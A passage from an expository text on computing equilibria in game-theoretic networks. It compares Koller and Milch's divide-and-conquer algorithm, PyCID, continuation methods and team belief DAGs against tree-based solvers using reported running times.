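Unlike truncation with a discount factor, this cutoff has no general error bound that shrinks with depth. In matching pennies, suppose that Even, at the bottom level, assumes Odd plays heads and therefore plays heads. An Odd who predicts this plays tails, an Even who predicts that plays tails, and an Odd who predicts that plays heads. The choices repeat every four levels and never converge to the equilibrium.

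## Measured running times with and without the full tree

A cutoff or a grid makes an infinite tree finite, but the resulting tree can still have far more leaves than a computer can store. Solvers for networks therefore try to build only small pieces of the tree, or none of it. How much they can skip depends on which decisions rely on each other.

### When one decision relies on another

Koller and Milch say that a decision D strategically relies on another decision D′ if some rule for D is optimal under one strategy profile but stops being optimal when only the rule at D′ changes.

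This wording has a gap. In the warehouse game, robot two sees how fast robot one moves, so it shouldn't need to know robot one's rule. But if robot one always moves slowly, robot two loses nothing by following the rule "never patrol", and that rule becomes a mistake once robot one speeds up. The 2021 definition by Hammond and colleagues has an extra clause about contexts of probability 0, meant to exclude cases like this one, where the rule was a mistake only in a context that never arose.

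A modeler can use the arrows to test for reliance. The modeler adds an imaginary parent to D′ to represent the choice of rule there, then checks whether information can travel from this parent to a payoff that D affects and that belongs to the player choosing at D, given the option chosen at D and everything that player knows. Information can travel along arrows in either direction. A known variable in the middle of a path normally blocks it, but if two arrows on the path meet at a variable, the path is open only if the player knows that variable or one downstream of it.

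Bob's decision about the tree doctor doesn't rely on Alice's poisoning rule, because the path from the poison to the tree's death runs through the tree's sickness, which Bob sees. In the hiring game, the firm's decision does rely on the worker's rule. The path goes from the rule to the degree, back up to temperament, and on to the firm's payoff. It is open because two arrows meet at the degree, which the firm sees.

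The test never misses a case of reliance, but it can report one that the game's actual numbers rule out, as in the price-war example. Testing all the decisions takes time at most quadratic in the number of variables.

The relevance graph shows which of the players' decisions rely on which others, with an arrow from D′ to D if D relies on D′. (Koller and Milch drew these arrows the other way round in 2001 and reversed them in 2003.) Decisions that rely on each other, directly or through a chain, form a group, and the groups can always be ordered so that each relies only on earlier ones.

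| Game | Who relies on whom | Groups in solving order |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robots | speed relies on patrol | patrol; speed |
| Tree Killer | patio relies on doctor; poison relies on both | doctor; patio; poison |
| Hiring game | each decision relies on the other | both together |
| Road with six landowners | each owner relies on the owners across the road and to the south | row 3; row 2; row 1 |

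### Solving one group at a time

Koller and Milch's divide-and-conquer algorithm works through the groups in this order:

1. Give every decision an arbitrary rule that uses all its options with positive probability.
2. Take the next group, and treat every decision outside it as a chance variable that follows its current rule.
3. Convert this smaller game into a tree and solve it.
4. Replace the group's rules with the solution, and go back to step 2 until no group is left.

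In the Tree Killer game, the algorithm first builds a four-leaf tree for Bob that branches on the tree's sickness and the doctor. The patio decision then needs eight leaves and the poisoning decision two. The total is 14 leaves, only slightly fewer than the full tree's 16. But a solver that compares complete plans now examines only 4 + 16 + 2 = 22 plans, one decision at a time, while the strategic form of the whole game has 128 cells.

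Koller and Milch prove that the result is a Nash equilibrium if every player has perfect recall. After solving a group, the algorithm changes only rules that the group doesn't rely on. These changes can't spoil the group's solution even together, because making them one at a time would never affect it.

A player can't gain by changing rules in several groups at once either. Of the changed groups, the one the algorithm solved first doesn't depend on the player's other changes, so restoring its original rules can't lower the player's payoff. The same argument applies to each remaining group in turn, so the player can undo all the changes without lowering the payoff.

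The algorithm saves nothing if all the decisions form one group, as in the hiring game, because it then converts the whole network, just as a modeler without the relevance graph would.

### Thirty-four landowners in 2001

Koller and Milch tested the algorithm on the road-building game, with three types of building and three values for each owner's private information. Owners rely on the neighbor across the road, whose building they can't see, and on the owner directly to the south, who hasn't built yet. They don't rely on the owners to the north, because they see those buildings. The groups are therefore pairs of owners who face each other, and the algorithm starts at the southern end.

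The small tree for a pair branches on two decisions, two pieces of private information and the two buildings immediately to the north. These are six variables with three values each, which gives 3⁶ = 729 leaves, or 81 in the first row, where nothing stands to the north. For 34 landowners, the 17 small trees have

16 · 729 + 81 = 11,745

leaves in total. The full tree has 3⁶⁸, or about 2.8 × 10³².

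Koller and Milch used Gambit to solve each small tree. Solving the road with 34 landowners took about 1 hour and 21 minutes, or just under five minutes per pair on average. They report that the time grows polynomially with the number of landowners, and Milch and Koller later describe the growth as linear.

The paper gives no running time for the full tree because it describes standard solvers as infeasible even for short roads. The experiment therefore shows that the method can solve a game whose tree is too large to write down, but it doesn't measure a speedup. The 81 minutes also reflect the computers and the version of Gambit available in 2001, so they would be a poor guide to the time needed today, although the leaf counts are still the same.

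### Nine players and 512 leaves

In 2023, Hammond and colleagues directly compared running times with and without the full tree. They used games in which every player chooses heads or tails at the same time. Player one gets 1 if everyone chooses heads and 0 otherwise. The other players come in pairs, and each pair plays matching pennies. The games had between one and nine players.

They solved the games with Gambit and with PyCID, their open-source Python library for games represented as networks. Two years earlier, they had noted that there was much software for game trees and tables but none for these networks. PyCID solves a network's subgames in turn, much as Koller and Milch's algorithm does, but it can return every subgame-perfect equilibrium that doesn't involve randomization, rather than just one. For two-player games, it can also find equilibria that do involve randomization, by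 passing a table of plans to another library, Nashpy.

Each running time is the mean of seven runs. With nine players, finding an equilibrium took about a thousand times longer in the tree than in the network.

This gap arises because the network shows that each of the four pairs playing matching pennies can ignore everyone else. PyCID solves their four games separately, and everyone in them chooses heads with probability 1/2. Player one then compares an expected payoff of (1/2)⁸ = 1/256 for heads with 0 for tails, and chooses heads. The size of the tree can't explain the gap, because a tree for nine two-way choices has only 2⁹ = 512 leaves. The network isn't much smaller, since player one's payoff depends on all nine choices and its table alone has 512 rows.

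In the tree, information sets hide every move from the players below it, so the tree has no proper subgame, whatever order the players are placed in. A tree solver must therefore solve a single nine-player game. If it searched by guessing whether each player uses only heads, only tails or both, there would be 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations, compared with 4 · 9 = 36 for four separate pairs. Guessing that nobody randomizes doesn't help, because matching pennies has no equilibrium without randomization.

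Hammond and colleagues chose this family of games to show how useful a network's subgames can be. The gap in solving times can be very large, and the explanation for it suggests that other games made of small independent parts would behave similarly. However, the results don't establish how common such games are in practice. According to the paper, solving times will be comparable if neither the network nor the tree has a proper subgame, as in the original hiring game.

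Running time also depends on the particular program. A tree solver could begin by checking whose payoffs depend on whose moves, and would then find the same pairs. The measured gap therefore does not establish a minimum running time for tree solvers. Theoretical results can establish one, but usually only for the worst case.

### Leaving out observations that don't matter

Divide-and-conquer works well on the road because the owners see only one row to the north. In the variant where they see every building to the north, the groups are still pairs, but the tree for the pair in row k has to branch on 2(k − 1) buildings and four other variables. That gives 3²ᵏ⁺² leaves, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ for the 17th row, which is far too many.

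Milch and Koller's method for removing observations solves this problem. They call an observation ignorable at a decision if the decision always has an optimal rule that doesn't use it, whatever the numbers in the tables and whatever rules the others follow. The test again follows paths in the network, checking whether information can travel from the observation to the player's relevant payoffs, given the player's choice and other observations.

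A simple algorithm that deletes ignorable observations one decision at a time removes nothing on this road. The algorithm described earlier deletes all observations and then restores those that matter. It keeps only the private information and the nearest row, so each small tree again has at most 729 leaves.

Milch and Koller prove that the reduction creates no new Nash equilibria if all players have sufficient recall. The reduction never makes a decision rely on more decisions than before, so the groups can't grow. If no decisions rely on each other in a cycle, both algorithms give the same result. Milch and Koller report no running times, so the evidence for this method consists of proofs and counts.

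Another of their stories about a movie star and a robot shows how the reduction can lose an equilibrium that both players prefer. The robot knows which of two restaurants has better food, but only wants to eat where the star eats. The star only wants good food, and sees where the robot goes before choosing. Each gets 1 for success and 0 otherwise. In the best equilibrium, the robot goes to the better restaurant and the star follows, so both get 1.

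If the star always follows, the robot succeeds wherever it goes, so the robot's knowledge of the food is ignorable and the algorithm deletes it. The star then learns nothing about the food from the robot's choice, so the algorithm also deletes the star's observation of that choice. If each restaurant is equally likely to be the better one, the star's expected payoff falls to 1/2. The robot may also lose, unless the two settle on the same restaurant.

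### Following an equilibrium through the network

When all decisions belong to one group, a solver can still avoid the tree by calculating expected payoffs directly in the network. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games*, by Ben Blum, Christian Shelton and Daphne Koller, does this. The method starts with an easy game, in which players get bonuses for certain options that are large enough to make the equilibrium obvious. It then gradually removes the bonuses while tracking the equilibrium.

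Matching pennies shows how this works. Give Even a bonus of 10λ for choosing heads, and begin with λ = 1. Even then chooses heads whatever Odd does, and Odd responds with tails. As λ falls, this remains an equilibrium until λ = 0.2, where heads gives Even −1 + 2 = 1, the same as tails. At that point λ stays fixed while Even's probability of heads falls from 1 to 1/2, which makes Odd indifferent as well. After that, λ falls from 0.2 to 0, and Odd's probability of heads rises as

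1/2 − 5λ/2

When the bonus is gone, both players choose heads with probability 1/2, which is the equilibrium of the original game.

At every step, the method must calculate how each player's payoffs respond to small changes in the others' strategies. In a tree, this requires summing over the leaves. Blum and colleagues instead divide the network into overlapping clusters of variables and use these to calculate the joint probabilities they need. The time per step depends heavily on the size of the largest cluster. In a game like the road, where players affect only their neighbors, that size can remain constant as players are added. The time per step then grows with the cube of the number of strategy probabilities.

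The method requires perfect recall, and its number of steps has no known limit. Small numerical errors can push it off the correct path and into a loop. When this happens, it restarts with different bonuses.

The experiments, first published in 2006, used two families of networks in which all decisions form one group, so divide-and-conquer would not have helped. In the first, 2 to 21 players form a chain, and each has three options and random payoffs. In the second, 2 to 9 landowners each make a plan, receive an unreliable report of a neighbor's plan, and then build. Blum and colleagues did 20 test runs for each size and compared their method with Gambit and with a version of the method that works on the tree.

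The version for trees was faster than Gambit, but both needed too much time and memory for the larger games. The road with nine landowners has 26 two-way variables, so its tree has

2²⁶ = 67,108,864

leaves. The network method solved it, and all but two of the 20 runs at that size succeeded without a restart. Roads with eight landowners needed 1.2 restarts on average, so a larger game wasn't always harder. The measured time per step fitted the predicted cubic curve well.

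This comparison is more informative than the road experiment of 2001 because tree solvers ran on the same small games. It favors the tree solvers, since their times exclude the conversion from network to tree. However, the method required every sequence of a player's moves to have a probability of at least 10⁻⁴, so its solutions can differ slightly from exact equilibria of the original game.

### Merging repeated situations for teams

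The merged graph that Carminati and colleagues use for forgetful players also works for teams. Zhang, Farina and Sandholm (2022), in *Team Belief DAG*, introduced it for two teams with opposite interests whose members can agree on a plan before the game but can't talk during it. ("DAG" stands for directed acyclic graph, which has arrows but no cycles.)

Their construction gives each team a coordinator who sees only what all the team's members know. The right move may depend on a member's private information, so the coordinator chooses a prescription, which gives one move for each information set that the team might currently be in. The coordinator's situation is the set of tree nodes that are still possible.

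Suppose one partner sees one of three cards and makes one of three bids, and the other partner hears only the bid. A prescription names a bid for each card, so there are 3³ = 27. After a bid, the coordinator knows which cards would have led to it. If a separate node follows each prescription and bid, there are 57 nodes:

- 3 prescriptions use a single bid and lead to one node each.
- 18 use two bids and lead to two nodes each.
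- 6 use three bids and lead to three nodes each.

But many of these nodes represent the same situation. For example, four different prescriptions lead to "the bid was one and the card was the first". Each of the three bids has only seven possible sets of cards, so merging the duplicates leaves 21 nodes.

The savings grow in longer games. Carminati and colleagues show that the unmerged version can have on the order of bᵈᵏ nodes, where b is the largest number of options, d is the depth of the original tree and k measures how much the team members' information differs. Ignoring constant factors, with b = 2, d = 10 and k = 3, this is about a billion nodes, while the merged graph has at most about 166,000. Carminati and colleagues also show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, every algorithm needs a growing amount of computation to handle extra options when k is large, even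 with only one player.

Merging makes teams with different information easier to handle, but the bound for the merged graph still includes the number of nodes in the original tree as a factor. The enormous tree produced by a network of 100 simultaneous decisions would therefore still be a problem.

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, standard learning algorithms on the merged graph beat earlier methods by a large margin in almost every game.

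*Enhanced Equilibria-Solving via Private Information Pre-Branch Structure in Adversarial Team Games* (2024) tests a different way of shrinking the converted game. On variants of poker and the card game Goofspiel, the new conversion was several orders of magnitude faster than an earlier one, TPICA. In one case, it still failed to reach an approximate equilibrium within 100,000 seconds (nearly 28 hours).

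### Solvers for many players in 2025

A game with many players can be hard to solve even without a large tree. *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* (2025) tests solvers on random games where all players move at once, built on the player networks of Kearns, Littman and Singh. Its new method searches for an equilibrium by dividing the space of strategies into smaller regions and discarding those that can't contain one.

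Both versions of this method solved all 96 test games, as did the existing solver ADIDAS. Two other approaches ran out of time on 77 and 76 of the games. All runs used the same 16-core desktop computer, so the differences come from the algorithms, not the hardware.

The test games have no chance events and no observations, so each player has one information set. They show how much the choice of solver matters once a game is in a suitable form, but not how much time a network saves when players act in sequence and see some of what has happened.
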